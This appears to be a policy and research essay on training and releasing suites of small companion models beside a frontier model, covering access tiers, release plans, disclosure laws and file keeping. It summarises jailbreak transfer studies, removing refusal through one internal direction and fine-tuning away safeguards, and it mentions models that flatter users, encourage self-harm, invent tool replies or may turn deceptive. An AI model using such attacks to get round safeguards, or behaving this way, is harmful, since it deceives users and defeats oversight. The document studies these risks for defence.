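| Results from in-house work | Read and reanalyse what the developer measured | The developer chooses the questions |
| Questions on request | Send in tests for the developer to run | Follow-up is slow, and outsiders can't examine the model's internals |
| Secure environment | Study weights, checkpoints and perhaps data on controlled machines | The developer reviews what leaves, and places are limited |
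| Weights under agreement | Use their own machines and tools after vetting | A copy may leak, and vetting favours established researchers |
| Gated download | Download the weights after accepting terms | The gate may not check who they are or what they plan to do |
| Full public release | Copy, change and republish everything | Nobody can take it back |

#### Questions and secure environments

When a developer runs tests on request, outsiders have to trust that the right model answered. Chang and colleagues found that a model's rates of non-refusal on just 50 random jailbreak prompts identified its pretraining run from among 75 candidates 98 per cent of the time. To check which model is answering, an auditor could record these rates for every companion model at the start and repeat the 50 prompts later. The researchers showed this only for models with the same kind of post-training, so the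 check might fail if the developer had fine-tuned the model in some other way.

A secure environment suits the parts of a suite that outsiders need to examine but don't need to keep. For example, a researcher could search the training data for the source of a strange phrase and leave with a count of the matches but none of the text. Embedded evaluators already work in a similar way, though on flagship models.

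#### Programmes for outside researchers

Developers' programmes for outside safety researchers have mostly covered their flagship models. OpenAI gave some academics access to GPT-4 fine-tuning in 2023. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited researchers to apply by 10 January 2025 to test its next frontier models before release. They could develop tests for dangerous abilities or build controlled demonstrations of serious harm. The embedded assessments OpenAI announced in November 2026 provide much deeper access, including samples of checkpoints, but only to four chosen organisations.

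A programme for a companion suite could admit more people than these. The suite's models are small enough to run on a university's own machines, and a leaked 1-billion-parameter model would do much less damage than a leaked flagship.

#### Thinking Machines' staged approach

Thinking Machines, which released the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026, proposes widening access in stages in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The company would first let a limited group query a model, and people defending computer systems could use this time to find and fix weaknesses. The public would get monitored access later. Vetted defenders could also fine-tune the model, and vetted safety researchers could study its internals. The company might eventually release the weights, but it does not treat release as automatic.

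Hosted fine-tuning would be especially useful for a companion suite. Tinker, a fine-tuning service, lets users train a model with their own data and methods while the provider keeps the weights and can monitor use and withdraw access. A team could repeat much of the jailbreak study by Chang and colleagues this way without downloading the base models, though it could not examine the models' internals.

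Thinking Machines has not yet said what evidence would justify moving from one release stage to the next, or what would stop the process, though it says it plans to publish a more detailed framework. Without such rules, a company could keep a model at an early stage indefinitely and still describe its release as staged.

#### Apertus and gated downloads

The gate on Apertus 1.5 records that each user has accepted the acceptable-use policy and gives the team a way to send updates. It is closer to a register than a vetting process. The models' Apache 2.0 licence also allows redistribution, so copies can reach users who never saw the gate. A register like this could still help a companion suite's owner warn users about a faulty checkpoint or find out which groups are using the models.

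Apertus also went through a more restricted stage before its release. According to Xu and colleagues, independent safety evaluators had early access to versions with the tendency to refuse removed, so they could test the models' underlying abilities. Separately, about 50 engineers and experts from 15 organisations tried the models a month before release to check whether the models were ready for use.

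### Whether to open a suite

#### The case for keeping it in-house

Releasing weights is irreversible. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that it had become excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version, which it could not have done with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Users can also fine-tune an open model to remove its safeguards, and no known defence holds up against enough fine-tuning.

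A companion suite carries an additional risk because it resembles a product that many people use. An attacker could practise on the small models for months without anyone watching, then try the most successful attacks on the flagship. Competitors could study the same models to learn about the architecture and how the recipe scales. The developer would bear these risks, while much of the benefit would go to others.

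How much an attacker would gain depends on whether weaknesses carry over from one model to another. Chang and colleagues compared models of equal size. They called a prompt reliable on a model if it got past the safeguards at least nine times out of ten. They also compared pairs of attack templates (reusable wordings that can carry many different requests) to see whether the one that worked better on the first model also worked better on the second.

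| What the two models share | Chance that a prompt reliable on one is reliable on the other | Chance that a template's lead of 10 to 20 points reverses |
|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| The same recipe, in different pretraining runs | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither the recipe nor the pretraining run | 58.7% | 26.6% |

Many attacks carry over from one model to another, but an attacker who practised on a model with the same recipe as the target would have an advantage of only about two percentage points over one who used a model with a different recipe. Attackers can already practise on plenty of open models. If this pattern held for a flagship, publishing its companion models would add little to the risk of jailbreaks.

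The study's finding might not hold for a flagship model, since the study used models of 1 billion parameters, all with similar safety training. A flagship is much larger and has more elaborate post-training, which a company's companion models might share when no public model does. In 2023, Zou and colleagues also showed that attacks developed on small open models can work on much larger commercial ones. Their result supports the general worry about practising attacks on small models, but it doesn't show that a companion model would be better for this than any other.

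A developer can directly measure the added risk from a model's dangerous knowledge. Before releasing Inkling, Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests and compared them with open models that people could already download. The altered versions gave no new help with the biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber tasks tested. According to *Physics of Language Models*, Inkling has 975 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as the largest model in the 18-model suite. It would be surprising if an 8-billion-parameter model gave new help in a similar comparison, though unusual training data could make one more dangerous than its size suggests.

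The loss of trade secrets is harder to address. A developer could release the weights only after its next flagship model is out, when competitors would have less to learn from them. It could also keep the data and the scaling rule private permanently. Neither step would prevent the loss completely.

#### The case for opening it

Outsiders ask questions that a model's developers did not think of or have time for. A committee deciding who could use DataDecide might have rejected the jailbreak study by Chang and colleagues, because Ai2 built the models to compare datasets.

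Thinking Machines argues more broadly that people know how shallow refusal training can be only because researchers could study open weights. Those researchers found that removing a single direction from a model's internal state can stop it from refusing, and that much of the safety training affects only the first few tokens of an answer. Casper and colleagues likewise point to DeepSeek R1, whose release allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier.

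Apertus has some smaller but well-documented examples. Users of the first version reported that it broke down in long conversations, especially when they switched languages. The developers' benchmarks had not measured this, so the team added an automatic test for repetitive text. Before the release of version 1.5, the company OnPrem.ai found that a wrong setting was making the larger model request information from a tool and then invent the reply instead of waiting for it. The team corrected the setting.

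Access to the internals has also helped. Researchers tried to build a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to detect when the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model was making things up. The method had worked on a Llama model but failed on Apertus. The researchers found that the numbers inside Apertus grew about a hundredfold towards its later layers, and the probe worked well after they corrected for this. The result gave Apertus's developers a reason to revisit part of the training method. Xu and colleagues collect such studies, including negative results, on a public website.

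However, several of these discoveries did not need a full public release. OnPrem.ai had early access to a limited preview, and users can report a breakdown in a long conversation without having the weights. The findings about refusal came from models that were already open, which researchers can keep using. Opening a frontier company's suite therefore helps only with what is specific to its recipe and what people would miss under more restricted access.

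That benefit could still be substantial. For instance, if a company's reinforcement learning makes its models deceptive, researchers with only public models may never find out. They would need the company's post-trained models from several seeds, but not its data or training code. A partial release is therefore more attractive than keeping the suite private or publishing everything. Casper and colleagues also stress that openness about methods and evaluations matters, not just openness about weights. A developer can share much of this information without releasing the models.

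### A release plan for one suite

Suppose a developer has trained the 18-model suite at 100 tokens per parameter, with ten models of 1 billion parameters, five of 3 billion and three of 8 billion. It has also trained one 1-billion-parameter model on all of the flagship's text. It has post-trained every model twice and is willing to disclose the architecture. An embedded outside team has access to the job log. The developer could then release the parts as follows.

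| Part | Who gets it | When and in what form |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for the runs and tests | Everyone | Before training starts |
| Results | Everyone | On completion, for every run and question; harmful prompts appear only as codes, and responses stay private |
| Final weights, 1B and 3B | Anyone who accepts the terms | After the misuse tests, with base and post-trained versions |
| Final weights, 8B | Vetted researchers under agreement | After the misuse tests; gated download six months later |
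| Model trained on the full text | Researchers in a secure environment | On completion; wider release only after tests for memorised text |
| Checkpoints from general pretraining | Anyone who accepts the terms | With the final weights of each size, without optimiser state |
| Checkpoints from later stages | Researchers in a secure environment | On completion, with optimiser state at the end of each stage |
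| Training logs | Everyone | Loss relative to the average of the seeds, with all restarts; the outside team sees the full logs |
| Data order | Researchers in a secure environment | Document codes with broad categories |
| Training data | No copies | A public summary, and a search tool in the secure environment |
| Code | Everyone, in part | Programs for loading and testing the models; only the outside team sees the training code and scaling rule |

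The misuse tests would follow the method Thinking Machines used for Inkling. The developer would fine-tune a few companion models to stop refusing, then compare them with open models of similar or greater ability. If a companion model was clearly more capable than the open models in a dangerous area, models of that size would stay in the secure environment.

The model trained on the full text needs separate treatment because it is more likely than the short-run models to have memorised personal or licensed text. It was trained on every document in the flagship's data, including those that the flagship's recipe repeats. Testers could give the model the beginnings of sensitive documents and check whether it continues them word for word.

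Later checkpoints stay in the secure environment because comparing them would show what the developer added at each stage. This protection is incomplete, since anyone can compare the last public checkpoint with the final weights. But that comparison would show only the combined effect of the later stages, and outsiders would have to guess their order.

A researcher studying flattery could do most of her work without special permission. She could begin with the public results and find, for example, that six of the ten 1-billion-parameter models flatter users. She could then download those models and the early checkpoints to see whether the difference between runs was already present before post-training. If the difference appeared only later, she would apply to use the secure environment, where she could test the later checkpoints and search the data from that stage.

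The six-month rule for the largest models should take effect automatically unless the outside team or the developer gives a specific written reason for a delay. Without this default, nobody would have to explain why the weights were still private. The developer should publish the reason, leaving out any dangerous details.

The developer's lawyers and security staff should approve every row of the table before the first run starts. If they refuse to release the weights for one architecture, as happened with most of the models in *Physics of Language Models*, the team can still change the design or arrange secure access. If they refuse after training, the team would have to either leave those models unused by outsiders or pay for new ones.

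## Making the arrangement last from one frontier model to the next

A companion suite represents one training recipe. If the developer filters its web pages differently for the next flagship, the old suite still shows how much models trained on the old pages vary, but it no longer represents the model people are using. For each new flagship, someone has to decide whether to train a new suite or update part of the old one. The developer also needs a reason to take part again, which could be its own pledge, a contract or a law.

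### When to rebuild and when to update

Recipes change often, even within one family of models. Marin planned to train its 32-billion-parameter model by scaling up an existing recipe, but it took most of the data from a different web collection than it had used for its 8-billion-parameter model. Each batch also held about 33 million tokens instead of 4 to 13 million. During the run, a change of processors led Marin to cut the batch by 6 per cent for about 2,500 steps. The new data would require a new companion suite, but the brief cut in batch size would probably need only an entry in the log.

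| Change in the frontier recipe | What to train again | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training data or reinforcement-learning environments | Post-training, on the existing base models | All pretraining runs |
| Midtraining data | Everything after general pretraining | General pretraining runs, if their optimiser state survives |
| A larger flagship with the same recipe | One larger size | All existing runs |
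| Pretraining data, tokenizer, architecture or optimiser | Everything | Test code, and old results for comparison |

A partial update can still take a lot of compute. For the 18-model suite with one long run, repeating the post-training would take 36 per cent of the original GPU-hours.

Reusing the base models does make the comparison more precise. If the old and new post-training start from the same base models, and each base model's quirks affect both versions equally, the quirks cancel out. Based on the variance shares in the jailbreak study by Chang and colleagues, the developer then needs little more than a third as many models to detect the same change. But if the original base models happened to be unusual, every later update will be too.

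It is harder to judge whether a small change to pretraining matters. The developer could train three 1-billion-parameter models with the new recipe and compare them with the ten in the old suite. Training them on 100 tokens per parameter would take about 1,700 H100-hours, which would cost $2,500 to $5,000 to rent. The comparison would detect a difference of two standard deviations about 80 per cent of the time. Given the spread in the jailbreak study, two standard deviations is a change of 7 percentage points in the failure rate, so the comparison would miss many smaller changes. Small changes can also add up, so each check should use the suite's original recipe as the baseline.

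Published results need an expiry rule too. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings list the assumptions they depend on and lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true. They also recommend scheduled reviews, with extra ones after events such as a new release. A suite's owner could do the same by listing the data version, architecture and post-training beside each result, and marking the result as historical when any of them changes.

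Outsiders can make some updates themselves if the recipe is public. Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of training, which was too far apart for a study of a period when the model does worse than chance at working out who receives something in a sentence. *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints* (2026) describes a new run of 10,000 steps, with a checkpoint saved every 50 steps through this period. The new model performed worst at step 2,850, though the original may have done so at a different step.

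### Voluntary pledges

A developer can make a pledge quickly because it needs nobody else's agreement, but it can also withdraw the pledge alone. Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, then dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

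A company that paused could lose its place in the market, whereas a suite that takes 1 per cent of the frontier run's compute would hardly delay anything. Developers would feel more pressure to drop a suite to protect trade secrets or avoid embarrassing results. Companies also keep some pledges, as Anthropic did when it gave METR the access it had promised to outside evaluators. But a developer would have to keep its promise of a companion suite for every flagship, including one it was rushing to release.

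*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) provides more direct evidence on whether developers repeat voluntary work. It examines how well developers documented pretraining for 41 releases or groups of releases from 17 model families. It scores each entry on 24 yes-or-no requirements from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led assessment of developers' openness. The average score was 8.9. The 14 most open entries scored between 14 and 18, and the 27 open-weight entries between 1 and 10.

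Ten families had more than one entry, which gave 24 comparisons between consecutive entries. The score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. This is weak evidence of a general decline, because if rises and falls were equally likely, 17 changes would split at least this unevenly about a third of the time. Still, developers often disclose less than they did before. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over six entries, while Llama's went from 10 to 6 and then to 8.

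A new release can lose credit for some disclosures even when its score stays the same. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17. OLMo 3 gained credit for describing its web crawling, the subject areas in its data and its computing hardware. It lost the credit OLMo 2 had earned for reporting the compute used in final training, who provided that compute, and which other models it depended on. Across all 24 comparisons, Islam and Zaman counted 28 gains and 38 losses.

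The audit can record a loss even when the developer has withdrawn no document and the facts are still available, because Islam and Zaman credited older documentation only if the newer release explicitly said it still applied. For example, Morrison and colleagues have published GPU-hours for Olmo 3, but the audit gave the release no credit for compute use. An AI model did the first round of scoring, and both researchers then checked every entry. The second could see the first's decisions, so the audit has no independent measure of its reliability.

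Islam and Zaman recommend that each release state which earlier descriptions still apply, which have changed, and where the evidence is. Each companion suite should include the same kind of record so that a researcher comparing two suites can tell whether an undocumented setting stayed the same or the team forgot to mention it.

### Contracts and funding conditions

A contract is harder to abandon than a pledge because another party can enforce it. It should define which releases trigger a new suite, the minimum sizes and seeds, the delivery date and the outside team's access. It should also bind any company that buys the developer. Finally, it should require the developer to keep an exact copy of the training data and code until the suite is finished, because nobody could make up for a missed suite later without that copy.

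Funders of the suite have limited leverage. A $1 million grant means little to a frontier developer, and withholding it would mainly hurt outside researchers. A large customer has more influence. Brundage and colleagues want governments to include auditing requirements in their purchasing, with the strictest ones for high-stakes uses such as health and defence. A government could add a companion suite to those requirements and make part of its payment depend on the developer delivering it.

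Contracts also end. A five-year agreement might cover several flagships, but the developer could refuse to renew it after a damaging result. The customer might not enforce the agreement, especially if the customer depended on the developer's product. A law would not need renewal and would apply to competitors too, so no company would be at a disadvantage for taking part.

### The analog-model proposal

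Upadhyay and colleagues presented the most detailed proposal for such a law at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. Their proposal would apply to any company that releases a frontier model, using existing definitions such as the one in the EU AI Act. Each frontier release would require a new analog model, so the duty would continue without anyone renewing it.

| Subject | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Size | 0.5 to 5 per cent of the frontier model's parameters |
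| Training | The same data and objectives, with the same or a similar architecture, followed by distillation from the frontier model |
| Deadline | One to three months after the frontier model's deployment, following a security evaluation |
| Publication | Weights, a model card, a general description of the data, and training or distillation scripts or equivalent documentation |
| Licence | Permissive, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, with optional bans on uses such as surveillance |
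| Timetable | Voluntary in the first year, possibly with incentives, and compulsory from the second |
| Oversight | Standard compliance reports, with possible audits by national AI safety institutes |
| Penalties | Fines scaled to the model's impact, temporary bans on new releases or deployments, and public notices of non-compliance |

The size range is meant to keep the analog cheap and hide the flagship's exact size. The delay would give the company time to add safeguards to the flagship before outsiders can study a related model. Upadhyay and colleagues compare the arrangement to American rules on generic drugs, under which a company discloses its formula and trial results but competitors must wait for its patent to expire. An AI company would get at most three months' delay and no patent, so its main protection would be that the analog is too weak to compete with the flagship.

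#### One model without extra seeds

The proposal requires only one analog per flagship, so researchers could not tell whether a trait came from the recipe or from chance. A law could instead require several small models for a modest increase in compute. Upadhyay and colleagues budget 7,400 GPU-hours for one analog with 8 billion parameters. Pretraining ten models with 1.5 billion parameters each, on 100 tokens per parameter, would take about 13,000 H100-hours. Those models would be just large enough to qualify as analogs of a flagship with 300 billion parameters.

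Lawmakers would also have to decide whether training on a representative sample of the flagship's text was enough, or whether to accept the much higher cost of training on all of it.

#### Distillation

Distillation also passes on traits the flagship acquired by chance, so if a finished analog flatters users, nobody could tell whether it learned to do so from the shared data or from the flagship.

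Requiring the company to publish the analog from both before and after distillation would help with this. The proposal's budget covers training the analog from scratch before distilling it, so a version without the flagship's influence would already exist. Publishing both versions would let researchers compare them and would take only a little extra storage. The law should state this requirement explicitly, because the proposal's conclusion describes the company's burden as just one extra distillation run, and a company might take that as permission to skip training from scratch.

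#### A general description of the data

Companies would have to describe only their data's sources, types and known limitations. They could keep the detailed data and any proprietary optimisers secret, so outsiders could not reproduce the analog or train more seeds, even with the scripts. Outsiders also could not search for the documents behind a strange behaviour, unless the law let them search the data in a secure environment.

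The proposal does not require intermediate checkpoints either. Without them, researchers who wanted to know when a trait appeared would have only the finished model to study.

#### Gaps in the legal terms

A limit based on "parameters" is ambiguous for a mixture-of-experts model. If a flagship has 2 trillion parameters but uses 300 billion for each token, the analog could have from 1.5 billion to 100 billion, depending on whether the limit applies to total parameters or those used per token. The proposal also has no rule for an analog that fails its security evaluation and is still dangerous after three months.

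Enforcement in the United States would rely on the Export Control Reform Act, but Congress would probably have to create a new power. The act lets the government restrict transfers of sensitive technology, which is very different from making a company publish something.

Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviour may appear only in frontier-scale models, and that research on transferring safety methods between model sizes is at an early stage. They call for regular reviews and trials of different deadlines, size limits and licences, and want large developers to adopt the policy voluntarily. The voluntary first year would be a good time to try several seeds and release the version from before distillation.

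### What current laws require

None of the main frontier AI rules in the EU, California, New York or Illinois requires a developer to train or publish a smaller version of its flagship. The rules mostly require documents about risks, and some of those documents could support a suite.

| Law | Main duties | Most useful part for a suite |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Up-to-date technical documentation and a public summary of training content; evaluations for models with systemic risk | The data summary |
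| California's frontier AI act | Published safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports | Public commitments in the framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, disclosures and incident reports | The duty to follow the framework |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | Audits, and five-year retention of redacted information |

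The state laws cover any frontier developer whose models people in those states can use (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). Illinois places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In New York, large developers will have to follow the frameworks they publish (Davis Polk, *New York joins California*, 2026).

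Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor will check whether the developer complies with the law. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the auditor will also assess the developer's internal controls for compliance. For five years, developers must also keep an unredacted copy of any information they withhold from published documents, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. That copy could help an auditor check an old claim, but the rule would not require developers to keep model checkpoints.

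A developer could use these laws to make its pledge more binding. If it promised a companion suite in its published framework as part of how it assesses catastrophic risks, an Illinois auditor could probably check whether it had trained one. The developer could still remove the promise, but Skadden notes that it would have to publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

The Illinois law also requires developers to publish a transparency report before they deploy a new or "substantially modified" frontier model (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). A contract or a future law could require a decision about the companion suite at the same point. That contract or law would need to give examples of substantial modifications, since new post-training might change a model's behaviour as much as new pretraining data would.

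Penalties would have to be large enough that companies would rather comply than pay them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the act caps penalties at $1 million per violation. The 18-model suite with one long run and post-training would cost $0.7 million to $1.4 million in rented compute, so under a similar cap, paying the fine might cost a company no more than complying. Temporary bans on new releases, as in the analog-model proposal, would be a much stronger incentive.

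### Keeping the files

An 8-billion-parameter run with as many checkpoints as Pythia takes about 2.5 terabytes at two bytes per parameter:

154 checkpoints × 8 billion parameters × 2 bytes ≈ 2.5 terabytes

Saving the optimiser state as well makes the storage needed about seven times larger. With the common Adam optimiser, the training program usually keeps a more precise copy of each weight and two running averages that guide its adjustments, at four bytes each. With the two-byte weight itself, that makes 14 bytes per parameter, or about 17 terabytes for the run. At an assumed $25 per terabyte per month, storage would cost about $740 a year without the optimiser state and $5,200 with it.

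For all 18 models, the same schedule would take 15 or 106 terabytes and cost about $4,500 or $32,000 a year. The cost grows with each new suite, and a backup with a second provider doubles it. The owner can avoid most of this cost by keeping the optimiser state at only a few points, as the Apertus team did.

The agreement should also name an organisation to hold the files and a successor to take over if the first organisation closes, changes owner or stops maintaining them. Ai2's loss of much of its OLMo team in 2026 showed that a secure budget is not enough. Anyone can back up public weights, but the successor would need the developer's permission in advance to take over restricted checkpoints and data records.

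If the developer holds the files, the outside team should keep a checksum for each one, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. The team could then check that the model under study is still the one the developer trained.

### Versions and errors

EleutherAI's handling of Pythia is a good example of how to replace a faulty suite. It retrained the models in 2023 to remove inconsistencies between sizes, but kept the old ones available for researchers who had already used them. The model card *pythia 70m* recommends the new version to new users and reports that it performs no differently on benchmarks. The card also includes a table of old and new names, because EleutherAI had renamed every model that January.

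Correcting a suite can have side effects. The retrained models used a faster method for calculating attention, which EleutherAI noted seemed to affect the range of some models' outputs. A later study by Michaelov and colleagues ran every Pythia model with 32-bit numbers because of a known problem with the 16-bit format used in training. A suite's documentation should state which number format to use, because researchers could otherwise mistake a rounding problem for a difference between models.

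Stanford's GPT-2 models show what can happen when someone finds a fault after release. Stanford CRFM (2021), the research centre that trained them, released more than 600 checkpoints per run. In 2023 a user reported that the GPT-2 Medium run with seed 21, named Arwen, seemed to be an outlier. Michaelov and colleagues later left the run out because of this issue.

A new user could easily miss the problem. Stanford CRFM's *Download Models* still lists Arwen among the five GPT-2 Medium runs. In early 2025, the file list on the model's download page, Stanford CRFM's *arwen-gpt2-medium-x21*, appeared to have no README, where a user would normally look for a warning. Losing one run from such a small set widens the 95 per cent interval for the average from 1.2 standard deviations either side with five seeds to 1.6 with four.

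The holder of a suite should keep a faulty run available but label it clearly on every download page. The label should give the date, the affected checkpoints and the likely cause. If the fault came from a mistake in the set-up, the developer should train a replacement and give it a new name. If the cause is unknown, the run may be a genuine result of the recipe, so researchers should report findings with and without it.

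### Checking whether a suite is still usable

Before using an existing suite, a researcher can work through these questions.

- Does the current flagship use the same pretraining data, architecture and optimiser? If not, use the suite only to study the older recipe.
- Has the post-training changed? If so, the base models may still be useful, but their post-trained versions are out of date.
- Can the models do the task at all? If they all score no better than guessing, the suite is too small for the question.
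- How many sound runs remain at each size after excluding known faults? With fewer than three, the suite gives almost no information about chance.
- Do the files match their checksums, and do the models still reproduce a few published scores? If not, ask the holder before continuing.
- Who answers questions about the suite and publishes corrections? If nobody does, search issue reports and recent papers for faults that the download page may not mention.
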